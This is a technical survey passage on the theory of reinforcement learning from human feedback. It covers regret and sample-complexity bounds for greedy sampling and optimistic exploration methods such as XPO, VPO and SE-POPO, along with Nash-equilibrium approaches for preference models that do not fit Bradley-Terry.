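This result assumes that the algorithm observes a noisy score for each answer, as when a program checks a mathematical solution, rather than a comparison between answers. Zhao and colleagues expect known techniques to extend the result to comparisons but don't carry out the extension. The bonus is also as hard to compute for a large neural network as Xiong and colleagues' enhancer.

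### Dropping the bonus

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, by Wu, Shi and colleagues, appeared in October 2025. It removes the bonus and works with comparisons. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a prompt and sample one answer from the current policy and one from π₀.
2. Ask a labeller which is better.
3. Refit the reward to all comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
4. Use the Gibbs policy for the fitted reward as the next policy.

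"Greedy" means that the last step uses the fitted reward without adjusting it. The policy still explores because it samples its answers at random.

The reason it explores enough is a short lemma. Let f be any reward function with values between 0 and 1, and π_f its Gibbs policy. Then for every prompt and answer

exp(−1/β) ≤ π_f(a|x)/π₀(a|x) ≤ exp(1/β).

The ratio of any policy the algorithm might use, or of π\*, to the reference policy π₀ is exp(f(x, a)/β)/Z(x). The numerator lies between 1 and exp(1/β), and so does Z(x), because it is an average of such numerators over answers from π₀. All these policies therefore stay within a factor of exp(1/β) of π₀. This factor is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

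The lower limit stops the algorithm from abandoning an answer because of misleading early labels. In the three-answer example, suppose the fitted reward is 0 for C and 1 for A and B. At β = 1 the policy still gives C about 3.9% of the time, so the mistake soon comes to light. At β = 0.1 it gives C about five times in a million. (The second answer in each pair comes from π₀, so labellers would still see C there 10% of the time. Some later versions of the algorithm take both answers from the current policy.)

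The upper limit deals with rare answers, because it stops the best policy from relying on them. Take again an answer to which π₀ gives a probability of one in a million, and suppose its reward is 1 while every other answer has reward 0:

| β | exp(1/β) | Probability under π\* | Gap if the algorithm never finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million | 0.0000007 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7.4 in a million | 0.000002 |
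| 0.1 | 22,000 | 2.2% | 0.002 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% | 0.31 |

With a strong penalty, the algorithm can miss the best answer entirely and lose almost nothing on its objective. Exploration hardly matters under that objective, but the algorithm hasn't solved the exploration problem, which returns in full at β = 0.05.

### From the lemma to the regret bound

The proof for Bradley-Terry labels starts from the same quadratic bound on the gap. The fitted reward may be off by a constant for each prompt, which affects neither labels nor policies, so Wu and colleagues subtract its average error over answers sampled from π₀. This leaves the error in the reward difference between an answer and a typical answer from π₀. Step 1 collects the comparisons that measure this difference.

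The proof still uses the intermediate policy, which no longer needs a bonus. This policy and the current policy are both Gibbs policies for rewards between 0 and 1, so their probabilities differ by at most a factor of exp(2/β). The squared error on the intermediate policy's answers is therefore at most exp(2/β) times the squared error on the current policy's answers. The proof then bounds the sum over rounds in terms of the eluder dimension, as before.

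The theorem gives regret of order exp(1/β) · d · log(NT). It is meant to show the dependence on T, and the derivation in the appendix ends with a larger factor:

4 · (1/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · d · log(NT/δ),

where δ is the probability that the bound fails. The part in front of d is about 80 at β = 1 and about 53 billion at β = 0.1. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no round's gap can exceed 2. At β = 0.1 the bound is therefore uninformative until the algorithm has collected more than 26 billion comparisons. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary for greedy sampling. Some algorithms that explore deliberately avoid it.

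There may be little to learn in the settings where the bound is good. For rewards between 0 and 1, the untrained reference policy has a suboptimality gap of at most 1/(8β), which is 0.125 at β = 1 and 0.01 at β = 12.5.

The theorem also doesn't show that iterating helps. The same paper analyses an offline version, in which the developer fits a reward model once to a fixed set of comparisons. If both answers in each pair come from π₀, it needs about

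6 · (1/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · log(N/δ)/ε

comparisons. The online bound, converted with the averaging argument, has nearly the same form but an additional factor d. So the guarantee for one batch of answers from the untrained model is at least as good as the guarantee for the loop. This is probably a weakness of the proof, which uses only the current policy's closeness to π₀ and gives no credit for its answers becoming more like those of π\*. The two-stage analysis does give such credit, which is how it avoids the factor exp(2/β). The online bound is still useful to a developer who serves users during training and cares about the answers they receive.

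In Wu and colleagues' simulations, with six possible answers and five-dimensional prompts, greedy sampling did about as well as methods with an exploration bonus, though its total regret was slightly higher by the end. These runs used β = 1, and another set went as low as β = 1/3, where exp(1/β) is only about 20. Both sets support the theorem in the range where it was already informative, but they don't test greedy sampling under a weak penalty.

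### Sharper rates in 2026

Wang and colleagues analyse the same algorithm again and remove the eluder dimension. Their argument is also the simplest explanation of the logarithm. After t − 1 comparisons, the fitted reward's expected squared errors under all the past policies add up to at most a constant times log(NT). By the bounded-ratio lemma, each past policy resembles the intermediate policy up to a factor exp(2/β). The error on the intermediate policy's answers is thus at most exp(2/β) times the error in any past round, and so at most exp(2/β) times the average over past rounds. That average is of order log(NT)/t. Summing 1/t over the rounds gives log T, and the regret is of order

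(1/β) · exp(2/β) · log T · log(NT).

The bound doesn't depend on the eluder dimension because every round samples from roughly the same distribution. Each comparison is informative about all the answers that matter, so the learner doesn't encounter unfamiliar directions late in training. The bound still depends on log N, where N is the number of candidate reward functions. Approximating all linear rewards with d weights takes a number of candidates exponential in d, so log N is proportional to d. For linear rewards, the bound therefore falls from order d² to order d, but gains an extra logarithm.

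Greedy sampling has a better bound than a method that uses a bonus when exp(2/β) · log T is smaller than the eluder dimension. For a million rounds, the eluder dimension must exceed about 100 at β = 1 and about 7 billion at β = 0.1. Wang and colleagues see the same pattern in a small simulation with direct scores, where greedy sampling has much lower regret under a strong or moderate penalty, but the method with a bonus overtakes it as the penalty weakens.

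The logarithmic rate can't be improved much. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) studies a setting with K answers, direct scores and no prompts. It gives an algorithm with regret of order (K/β) · log²T and proves that no algorithm can do better than order (K/β) · log T in general. When the penalty is weak enough, the best possible regret returns to order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm uses an exploration bonus, so the result doesn't settle how much regret greedy sampling must incur.

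Learning from a fixed dataset has a sample-complexity lower bound too. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) shows that the number of samples must grow in proportion to how poorly the data covers π\*, measured by a ratio of probabilities. This dependence on coverage is therefore unavoidable when learning from a fixed policy's answers, rather than a result of loose analysis.

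### Scoring only the top answer

Even logarithmic regret grows without limit, because it includes every remaining error in the policy's probabilities. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) considers a measure that excludes most of these errors. It is the difference in true reward between the best answer to a prompt and the answer that the fitted reward scores highest, averaged over prompts. Kang calls this temperature-zero regret, because sampling at temperature zero always gives the highest-scoring answer.

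In the three-answer example, a reward model that underrates C by 0.2 still ranks C first, so its temperature-zero regret is zero, while its Gibbs policy has a gap of 0.0082. Kang proves that the expected total temperature-zero regret stays below a fixed constant however long the greedy loop runs. For a fixed set of comparisons between answers from π₀, this regret falls exponentially in expectation with the number of comparisons, so reducing it to ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons. These results are consistent with the logarithmic lower bound because the Gibbs policy's probabilities can keep improving after the ranking has settled.

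The proof needs a uniform margin, meaning that for every reward function in the class and almost every prompt, the best answer beats the second-best by at least some fixed Δ > 0. Together with a technical condition that keeps the class compact, this implies that a candidate reward function either picks the right answers or predicts labels detectably worse than the true reward function does. The probability that a detectably worse candidate still fits t comparisons best falls exponentially in t, so the sum of these probabilities is finite even over infinitely many rounds.

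In Kang's version of the loop, both answers come from the current policy, so the proof relies on the bounded-ratio lemma to show that labellers keep seeing pairs that expose a wrong candidate. As a result, the constant in the theorem's bound on total regret has an exponential factor of its own. For pairwise comparisons and centred rewards between −1 and 1, it grows like exp(8/β), which is about 3,000 at β = 1 and has 35 digits at β = 0.1.

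The margin assumption most obviously excludes prompts whose best answers are tied or nearly tied. Many prompts have several equally good answers. For example, "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." classify a friendly comment about equally well. Kang defends the margin on the grounds that people can't reliably tell very similar answers apart, so only differences large enough to affect behaviour should count. But that makes near-ties common, and the theorem doesn't cover prompts that have them among the best answers. Choosing the worse of two answers whose rewards differ by a small Δ adds little regret each time, but telling them apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² comparisons, so the total regret can be of order 1/Δ, which grows without limit as Δ shrinks.

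The margin also has to hold for every reward function that the learner might fit. Suppose that gradually changing the weights turns a reward function that ranks A first into one that ranks B first. Somewhere in between, the best two answers tie, and that reward function violates the condition. A class whose weights can vary freely over a connected range can therefore satisfy the condition only if all its members agree on the best answers, which leaves nothing to learn. The theorem suits a list of clearly distinct reward functions, but not ordinary linear or neural reward models.

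Kang's own simulation shows how hard the condition is to meet. It fits linear rewards, and the class includes the all-zero weights, which make every answer tie. Kang acknowledges that the condition therefore holds only for the true reward, not for the whole class. The program went through 47 randomly generated problems before it found one whose true margin was at least 0.2 for all 20,000 prompts. On that problem, the greedy loop's temperature-zero regret fell almost to zero within 100 rounds, for β between 1/3 and 1. The experiment suggests that the effect doesn't depend on the full condition, but a problem selected for its clear winners is a favourable test.

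Always giving the top answer also drops the KL penalty when the model is used. In the three-answer example with β = 0.5, the policy that always answers C has zero temperature-zero regret, but its value J is below that of the untrained model. If the penalty is meant to guard against errors in the reward model, judging policies by temperature-zero regret removes that protection and assumes that realizability makes it unnecessary.

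### Assumptions that remain

All the results for comparisons keep the standing assumptions, including the fixed label law, but the faster rates rely on some of them in new ways. For example, resetting π₀ to the latest policy after each round would break the bounded-ratio lemma. Each reset could multiply the allowed ratio by another exp(1/β), so ten resets at β = 1 could raise it to about 22,000. A wider reward range also increases the allowed ratio, since rewards between 0 and B make the factor exp(B/β).

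The bounded-ratio lemma involves no labels, so it holds however labellers behave. As in Xiong and colleagues' proof, the proofs use the fixed label law to bound the fitted reward's total squared error over all past rounds. The term that falls like 1/t depends on this bound. If outdated comparisons kept the model underrating C by 0.1 in the three-answer example, the gap would stay at 0.0022 instead of shrinking. Regret would reach about 2,200 over a million rounds and keep growing in proportion to T rather than logarithmically. A developer who needs only ε = 0.01 could still tolerate an error of that size, because the gap is quadratic in the error.

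## What exploration costs when the KL penalty is weak or rewards are large

The bounds for greedy sampling contain a factor of exp(2/β), and Wu and colleagues left open whether that factor is necessary. An example from Xie and colleagues shows that passive sampling does require exponentially many comparisons as β shrinks, though with a smaller exponent than in the greedy bounds, because labellers may never see the answer that matters. Many bounds also grow exponentially with the range of the rewards. In that case labellers do see the right answers, but one answer in each pair is so clearly better that the label reveals little.

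### Waiting for a rare answer

The example concerns an online version of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that does without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Gibbs formula in reverse. If π is the best policy for some reward r, then

r(x, a¹) − r(x, a²) = β log(π(a¹|x)/π₀(a¹|x)) − β log(π(a²|x)/π₀(a²|x)).

Substituting this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula makes the label probabilities depend only on π, so the developer can fit the language model directly to the comparisons. Online DPO, which is statistically a form of greedy sampling, samples both answers from the current policy and refits after each label.

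Suppose a prompt has a good answer with reward 1 and an ordinary one with reward ½, and π₀ gives the good one with probability p = exp(−1/(8β)). The learner chooses between two policies, π₀ and π\*. Until a pair contains both answers, the labels fit both policies equally well, so Online DPO may stay at π₀.

| β | p | Average number of comparisons until a pair contains both answers |
|---|---|---|
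| 0.05 | 8% | 7 |
| 0.02 | 0.2% | 260 |
| 0.01 | 4 in a million | 134,000 |
| 0.005 | 1 in 72 billion | 36 billion |

In every row, π\* gives the good answer more than 99.9% of the time, and π₀ has a gap of at least 0.33. Xie and colleagues prove that, for β below about 0.087, Online DPO can with constant probability keep a gap of at least 1/8 for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds. The proof breaks ties against the learner, but Online DPO has no rule that breaks them in the learner's favor.

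The KL penalty makes very rare answers not worth finding, which limits how long passive sampling has to wait. In this example, the probability below which an answer isn't worth finding is exp(−1/(2β)), or about one in 150 at β = 0.1, so passive sampling would work well enough. But this threshold depends on the reward difference divided by β. With a difference of 5 instead of ½ and the same β, it would be exp(−50). Small values of β also occur in practice. Li and Yan cite 0.01 to 0.02 as the best range for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

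### Comparisons with predictable results

Now suppose labellers do see both answers, and the good one is better by D. The bad answer wins with probability 1/(1 + e^D), so the first such upset takes 1 + e^D comparisons on average:

| D | Bad answer wins | Average number of comparisons until the first upset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 4 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 149 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 22,000 |
| 15 | 0.00003% | 3.3 million |

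Until a labeller prefers the worse answer, the likelihood keeps rising with the reward difference D, so the learner can't distinguish D = 10 from D = 15. This matters when labellers compare each of two good answers only with a bad one, as in Li and Yan's example with rewards of 0, 8 and 10.

*Avoiding exp(Rmax) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the exponential factor in earlier proofs to this effect. The factor enters when the proofs divide an error in label probability by the slope of the logistic curve to get an error in reward, much as γ enters Xiong and colleagues' bound. Better analysis alone can't remove the factor if the algorithm keeps collecting lopsided pairs.

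### Optimism without an uncertainty estimate

Xiong and colleagues' enhancer handles rare answers, but it needs an uncertainty estimate that nobody knows how to compute well for a large network. Two algorithms from May 2024 avoid this estimate. Both use optimism, which means acting on the most favourable reward function that still fits the data reasonably well.

Xie and colleagues' Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) draws one answer in each pair from the current policy and the other from π₀. It adds the term α · Σ log π(a′) to the DPO loss, where the sum runs over all answers a′ drawn from π₀ so far. A policy minimizes this loss by fitting the labels while giving low probability to the answers π₀ usually gives.

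In the two-answer example, the first comparison will almost certainly be between the ordinary answer and itself. Every candidate policy then has the same DPO loss, and the new term breaks the tie in favour of π\*, which rarely gives the ordinary answer. XPO therefore switches to the good answer after a single comparison, before anyone has judged it. If labellers disliked the new answer, a few dozen labels would usually reverse the switch. This self-correction requires the fixed label law, because the labels that correct a wrong guess must come from the same r\* that defines the target.

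XPO's guarantee needs a number of comparisons of order

C_cov · (V + R)² · e^(4R) · log N / ε²,

where N is the number of candidate policies, R is the reward range, and V bounds β · |log(π/π₀)| and is typically about as large as R. The coverability C_cov is different from the coverage constant in Xiong and colleagues' bound. To define it, choose the data distribution μ that best covers all the candidate policies at once, and take the largest remaining ratio π(a|x)/μ(a|x). In the two-answer example it is at most 2, because μ can be an equal mixture of the two policies, whereas the ratio to π₀ is close to exp(1/(8β)).

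The bound has no factor of exp(1/β), but it does have a factor of e^(4R), which is about 55 for R = 1 and 485 million for R = 5. Xie and colleagues considered exponential dependence on R intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, start from the reward model instead. Their algorithm, VPO, fits the reward that maximizes the likelihood plus α · J\*(r), where J\*(r) is the value of the best policy if r were the true reward. Adding a constant to every reward would raise J\* without changing the likelihood, so VPO requires rewards to average zero over answers from a fixed calibration policy π_cal.

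This requirement also makes the bonus easy to compute. For the Gibbs policy π_r, the quantity r(x, a) − β log(π_r(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) is the same for every answer to a prompt, and its average over prompts is J\*(r). Averaging over answers from π_cal, where r averages zero, gives

J\*(r) = −β · E[log π_r(a|x) − log π₀(a|x)].

A high value thus means a low probability for the calibration policy's answers. With π_cal = π₀, this is essentially XPO's term.

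The guarantee for VPO is much weaker. For linear rewards with d features and weights of length at most C, it bounds regret by a term of order exp(2C + C/β) · √(κdT), where κ is the largest ratio of π_cal to π₀. With C = 1, β = 0.1, d = 10 and κ = 1, guaranteeing an average gap of 0.1 would take about 26 trillion comparisons, before counting hidden constants and logarithms.

### Which answers to compare

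VPO does incur part of the exponential factor in its bound. Li and Yan construct a case with three answers that π₀ gives equally often, where the best has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. The calibration policy mostly gives the best answer. VPO samples both answers in a pair from its current policy, and with probability 4/9 the first pair doesn't include the best answer. When this happens, the most optimistic fit gives the best answer the lowest possible reward and one of the others the highest, because VPO measures every reward relative to the calibration policy. The next policy almost never gives the best answer, and its comparisons between the other two can't correct the mistake.

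With probability at least 16%, the gap stays above ½ for ½ · exp(R/β) rounds. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds, although sampling from π₀ would have found the best answer almost immediately.

XPO avoids this fault because it compares against π₀, the policy its bonus refers to. It can still fail in the example with two good answers. If π₀ gives each good answer with probability 1/κ, the failure can last for min{κ, e^R/2} rounds.

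Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, replaces the opponent as the policy improves. It works in about R stages:

1. Fix a sampler, which supplies one answer in every pair. In the first stage it is π₀.
2. Take the other answer from the current policy, and refit after each label with a bonus for the policy's estimated win rate against the sampler.
3. At the end of the stage, make a random mixture of the stage's policies the next sampler.

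If rewards run from 0 to 10, the worst answer beats the best about once in 22,000 comparisons. The learner can avoid measuring that difference directly by improving in stages. Each stage only needs to find a policy that clearly beats the current sampler, which raises the reward by a constant amount, and the next stage starts from that policy. Eventually the sampler is good enough that labellers mostly compare answers of similar quality, and a small shortfall in win rate then implies a small shortfall in reward. For any answer whose reward is at most 1 higher than the sampler's, the loss in reward is at most 20R times the loss in win probability.

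The resulting bound is of order d · R⁷ · log N/ε², where N is now the number of candidate reward functions. It shows that exponential dependence on R is avoidable under the Bradley-Terry model. Whether the bound is an improvement in practice depends on the reward range R. At R = 5, R⁷ is about 78,000, which is larger than the factor 1/γ² ≈ 22,600 in Xiong and colleagues' bound. At R = 10, R⁷ is 10 million, while 1/γ² is about 485 million.

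Two assumptions weaken the result. Chen and colleagues set β below order 1/√T, so the penalty is nearly absent and the guarantee covers only reward. They also assume that win probabilities are linear in d known features of the pair. A reward that is linear in a few features doesn't give linear win probabilities, so d may have to be much larger than the number of reward features. An appendix extends the theory beyond linear preferences with a more general complexity measure.

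Li and Yan's own algorithm changes the opponent every round. It compares the current policy with the previous one and measures optimism relative to that same previous policy, so the labels address the uncertainty that motivated the exploration. Its regret is of order

(τ + κ^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2))) · poly(A, R, log T),

where A is the number of answers. The constants τ and κ describe how far π₀ disagrees with labellers: whenever labellers prefer one answer to another by odds of at least τ, π₀ gives the preferred answer at least 1/κ times as often as the other.

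At β = 0.02, the exponent of T is 0.505, barely worse than √T, and κ = 1,000,000 contributes a factor of only 1.3. At β = 1, the exponent is 2/3 and the same κ contributes a factor of a million. A stronger penalty therefore makes this bound worse, while it improves the bound for greedy sampling. Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factors necessarily slows the rate in T. A developer with a strong penalty would simply use greedy sampling, because its exponential factor is then small.

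The larger obstacle is A, the number of possible answers. The analysis has no prompts and treats every answer as separate, and there are more than 10⁹⁰ possible answers of twenty tokens. The result shows which comparisons are worth collecting, but its bound is not useful for a language model.

### Whether the bonuses produce optimism

*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* questions whether such bonuses encourage exploration. The paper calls a bonus optimistic if it raises an answer's probability more when past policies have given that answer less often. In practice, the paper uses π₀ in place of the past policies. It proves that adding the best achievable value, J\*(r), to the reward-fitting objective leaves the policy unchanged under the usual KL penalty. With some other penalties, the bonus pulls the policy towards π₀.

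The result for the KL penalty depends on the arbitrary constant in the reward. DPO's usual convention is r = β log(π/π₀), which makes J\*(r) zero for every policy, so rewarding a high J\* has no effect. VPO's calibration chooses the constant differently, so its bonus doesn't vanish. The paper therefore treats the bonuses that XPO and VPO use in practice as valid special cases of its family, which also includes new ones, such as a bonus on the average of 1/π(a|x) over answers from π₀.

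This test of optimism is quite limited because an answer that is rare under π₀ isn't necessarily uncertain. Labellers may have judged it many times by round 20. The paper also gives no sample-complexity bound, so passing the test doesn't guarantee that the loop learns quickly. In XPO, the bonus works because the likelihood term constrains the policy wherever existing labels already determine which answer is preferred.

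### Gains in language-model experiments

All four papers compare exploration to iterative DPO, which samples passively. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are benchmarks in which a language model judges answers. The AlpacaEval scores here are adjusted for length.

| Method | Test | Passive | With exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | AlpacaEval 2 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| XPO | Arena-Hard | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| VPO | AlpacaEval 2 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
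| SE-POPO | Win rate, same judge as in training | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| SE-POPO | AlpacaEval 2 | 36.1 | 40.1 |
| General Exploratory Bonus (three variants) | Win rate on held-out prompts | 73.1 | 74.3 to 75.0 |
| General Exploratory Bonus (three variants) | AlpacaEval 2 | 25.7 | 24.9 to 28.3 |
| General Exploratory Bonus (three variants) | Mathematics, 16 attempts | 56.9 | 61.9 to 62.8 |

The gains from exploration on ordinary chat prompts are small. Xie and colleagues warn that repeated runs can differ by 3 to 4 points, which is more than XPO's advantage. VPO led by 2 points after its first round but had lost the lead by the third. When the General Exploratory Bonus paper reran both methods on a Llama model, XPO scored 72.4 and VPO 71.6, below passive sampling's 73.1. On a Mistral model, both scored slightly higher than passive sampling.

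Chen and colleagues argue that the fairest test uses the same judge in training and evaluation, and there SE-POPO gains only about one point. Its larger gain comes on a benchmark they consider less informative. They also used plain DPO to compare sampling both answers from the current policy with sampling one from the original model, π₀. The win rates were almost the same after two rounds (87.0% and 86.8%). After three, sampling both from the current policy led by 91.2% to 89.4%, as one would expect if comparisons with π₀ become predictable.

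These experiments are a weak test of the theorems. They use three large batches instead of thousands of small updates, and models or programs supply the labels. Xie and colleagues also sampled both answers from the current policy, contrary to their algorithm, and reduced the bonus to zero by the third round.

The mathematics experiment is closer to the theoretical setting. It excluded every problem that the starting model could solve within two attempts, leaving about 12,000 whose correct answers are rare under π₀, and used a program to check solutions. The best variant raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts from 57.8% to 65.8% on OlympiadBench and from 23.2% to 29.5% on AIME 2025. Exploration seems to help most when good answers are rare and easy to recognize.

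### Exploring with real users

Each theorem takes a particular kind of exploration as given:

| Algorithm | Pair that labellers compare | Policy that the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| XPO | Optimistic policy and π₀ | Best policy from any round, chosen with validation data |
| VPO | Two answers from the optimistic policy | Average over all rounds |
| SE-POPO | Optimistic policy and the stage's sampler | Random policy from the last stage |
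| Li and Yan's algorithm | Optimistic policies from successive rounds | Average over all rounds |

All four also assume that the developer finds the exact optimum of the objective, including the bonus, after every label. Xie and colleagues expect finding it to get harder as β approaches zero, which is when exploration matters most.

In Xiong and colleagues' method, only the enhancer explores, so users could receive just the main agent's answers. XPO trains the optimistic policy itself, so a developer who deployed it during training would be giving users exploratory answers. Suppose the ordinary answer to a question about a drug dose is safe, and an untested answer is dangerously wrong. In the two-answer example, XPO would give nearly everyone the untested answer until enough labels came in. A regret bound allows this because it restricts only the total loss, and each bad answer adds a limited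 amount to that total.

No developer could responsibly let a medical assistant explore like that. Such exploration might be acceptable for low-stakes choices such as tone or layout. Otherwise it has to happen before deployment, with paid labellers. This suits the guarantees for XPO and SE-POPO because they concern only the policy chosen at the end. The labellers need enough expertise to recognize a dangerous answer, and their prompts have to resemble those of future users.

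A developer can also rule out some answers in advance without losing the guarantee. If a fixed filter removes them from π₀, every Gibbs policy gives them probability zero, and π\* becomes the best policy over the remaining answers. But the filter would have to detect harmful answers that labellers have never judged, and those are among the answers an optimistic policy is most likely to sample.

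## Guarantees without the Bradley-Terry model

Every algorithm described so far learns a reward, either as a separate model or through the policy. If no reward function fits people's choices, none of the guarantees for comparisons applies, however well the algorithm explores.

Suppose labellers compare three answers to a prompt. They prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% preference means a reward difference of ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, so the first two preferences put A's reward 2 ln 1.5 ≈ 0.81 above C's. Labellers would then prefer A to C 69% of the time, but they do so only 40% of the time, so no set of rewards can produce all three preferences.

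Such a cycle can arise even when no labeller has circular preferences. If 20% of labellers rank the answers A, B, C, another 20% B, C, A, and another 20% C, A, B, while the remaining 40% choose at random, the pool produces exactly the percentages above. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example. If the pool is stable, the distribution of labels is fixed and only the Bradley-Terry formula fails.

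It is less clear how much cycles matter for language models. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, cite evidence of circular choices in human decision-making. They also note that Bradley-Terry reward models predict only about 70% of labels, but this is weak evidence because even the true reward function can't predict more than about 73% when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

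Ye and colleagues also trained a reward model and a model that reads both answers together, using the same data and starting network. With Llama 3 8B, the model that reads both answers was 94.8% accurate on reasoning questions, compared with 87.8% for the reward model. In the other three categories, their accuracies were within two points of each other. Preferring correct answers to incorrect ones creates no cycles, so the gain on reasoning probably comes from reading the answers side by side rather than from being able to represent cyclic preferences.

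### Preferences as a game

The general preference model replaces the reward with a function P\*(x, a¹, a²), the probability that a¹ beats a² on prompt x. The only restriction is that P\*(x, a¹, a²) and P\*(x, a², a¹) add up to 1. In a cycle every answer loses to some other answer, so "best policy" needs a new definition. The usual one comes from a game between two policies with the value

J(π¹, π²) = E[P\*(x, a¹, a²)] − β · E[KL(π¹ ‖ π₀)] + β · E[KL(π² ‖ π₀)].

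The first policy maximizes this value and the second minimizes it, each with a penalty for moving away from π₀. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own policy. This game has exactly one, in which both sides use the same policy π\*. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) note in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* that without the penalties, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy.

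The equilibrium satisfies a version of the Gibbs formula:

π\*(a|x) ∝ π₀(a|x) · exp(P\*(x, a, π\*)/β),

where P\*(x, a, π\*) is the probability that answer a beats an answer drawn from π\*. The win rate takes the place of the reward, but it depends on the policy itself. Suppose π₀ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in the cycle:

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
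| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

At β = 0.1, B loses probability because it is compared mostly with A, which beats it. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the equilibrium approaches one third for each answer. With a weak penalty, a reward-based policy would concentrate on a single answer, but here an opponent could beat that policy 60% of the time.

Even when the Bradley-Terry model is true, the game's equilibrium policy differs from the reward-based policy. In the earlier example, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and β = 0.5, the equilibrium policy gives the best answer 14% of the time, compared with 34% for the reward-based policy. A reward difference of 1 changes the win probability by only about 0.23, so the same β makes the penalty roughly four times as strong relative to the payoff. Ye and colleagues mention that using the log-odds of winning as the payoff would recover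 the original reward problem.

### Comparisons needed to find the equilibrium

A policy's gap is now the most an opponent can gain against it, which is ½ minus the value when the second player plays its best response. If the penalty is negligible, a policy with gap ε wins at least ½ − ε of its comparisons against any opponent.

Ye and colleagues prove a sample-complexity guarantee for this problem with the same division of labour as Xiong and colleagues' method. The main agent is the equilibrium policy for the maximum-likelihood estimate of P\*. The enhancer is the policy whose win rate against the main agent is most uncertain. With T rounds, where T is about twice the eluder dimension, each round needs

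18 · T · log(2TN/δ)/ε²

comparisons, where N is the number of candidate preference functions and δ is the probability of failure. At least one round's main agent then has a gap of at most ε.

With an eluder dimension of 10, a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the theorem guarantees ε = 0.1 after 20 rounds of about 740,000 comparisons each, or 15 million in total. That accuracy is no use in the cycle, where always answering A already has a gap of only 0.1 if the penalty is negligible. Guaranteeing ε = 0.01 requires 1.5 billion comparisons.

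The formula has no factor for the flatness of the logistic curve, because the gap is measured in win probability and the proof does not convert probabilities into rewards. But the same difficulty may still enter through the uncertainty measure. Ye and colleagues' bound on that measure for linear Bradley-Terry rewards contains a factor of 1 + e^B.

Ye and colleagues' guarantee for a fixed dataset shows why the loop needs new comparisons. It requires the dataset to cover π\* paired with every possible opponent, not just π\* itself. They think such coverage is unlikely for language models, and cite an Anthropic training run in which the average ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to those of π₀ exceeded e²⁵, or about 70 billion.

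In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu and colleagues prove a regret bound of order log T over T rounds, without an enhancer. They report that Ye and colleagues' result implies a weaker bound, of order √T. Wu and colleagues use the greedy loop described earlier, but fit a preference function and use its equilibrium policy. For a fixed dataset, they also reduce the number of comparisons needed from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε.

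The logarithm again comes from a gap that is quadratic in the error. Let π̂ be the equilibrium policy for an estimated preference function and π̃ the opponent's true best response to it. With π̂ fixed, the opponent faces an ordinary KL-regularized problem in which the reward of an answer is its chance of beating π̂. The gap is therefore

β · E[KL(π̂ ‖ π̃)].

Under the estimated preferences, π̂ is its own best response, so only the estimation error separates the two policies.

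Without the Bradley-Terry model, the dependence on β is worse, at least in the proofs. At β = 1, the coefficient in Wu and colleagues' offline bound is about 120 under the Bradley-Terry model and about 95,000 for general preferences. In the online case, Wang and colleagues find that the full factor multiplying the eluder dimension is (1/β) · e^(3/β) + (1/β³) · e^(9/β), which is about 10⁴² at β = 0.1. They reduce it to (1/β) · e^(1/β), or about 220,000, by bounding the gap directly in terms of errors on the pairs that labellers compare. A second version of their bound removes the eluder dimension but has a factor of e^(3/β).

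The improved factor, e^(1/β), is still large when training moves the policy far. By the bounded-ratio lemma, which also holds for equilibrium policies, a ratio of e²⁵ is possible only if β is at most 0.04, which makes the factor at least 70 billion.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) obtains fast regret rates with any strongly convex penalty, not just KL, for a family of preference functions that allows cycles.

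All these learning guarantees assume that the learner can compute the equilibrium exactly. With a weak penalty, simple updates can cycle from A to C to B, as each becomes the best reply to the last. The method of Zhou and colleagues first computes a trial policy, then updates the original policy against it. For a known preference function and step size s, each update multiplies the error by 1 − sβ. If sβ = 0.01, reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 460 updates. Noise in the estimated win rates leaves an error that grows like 1/β², so a weak penalty makes the computation harder too.

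Ye and colleagues tested an approximate version of their loop with three rounds of labels from a fixed preference model. The resulting policy beat a policy trained once on a fixed dataset 78% of the time. This shows that collecting new comparisons helps, but not that dropping the Bradley-Terry model does, because the experiment included no online Bradley-Terry method.

### What a false reward model learns

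Most developers still fit a Bradley-Terry reward model. If the model is false, its best-fitting scores depend on which pairs labellers compared, even with unlimited labels. Munos and colleagues show that when both answers in each pair come from the same policy, the fitted model reproduces each answer's average win rate against that policy, but not necessarily its win rate against each individual answer.

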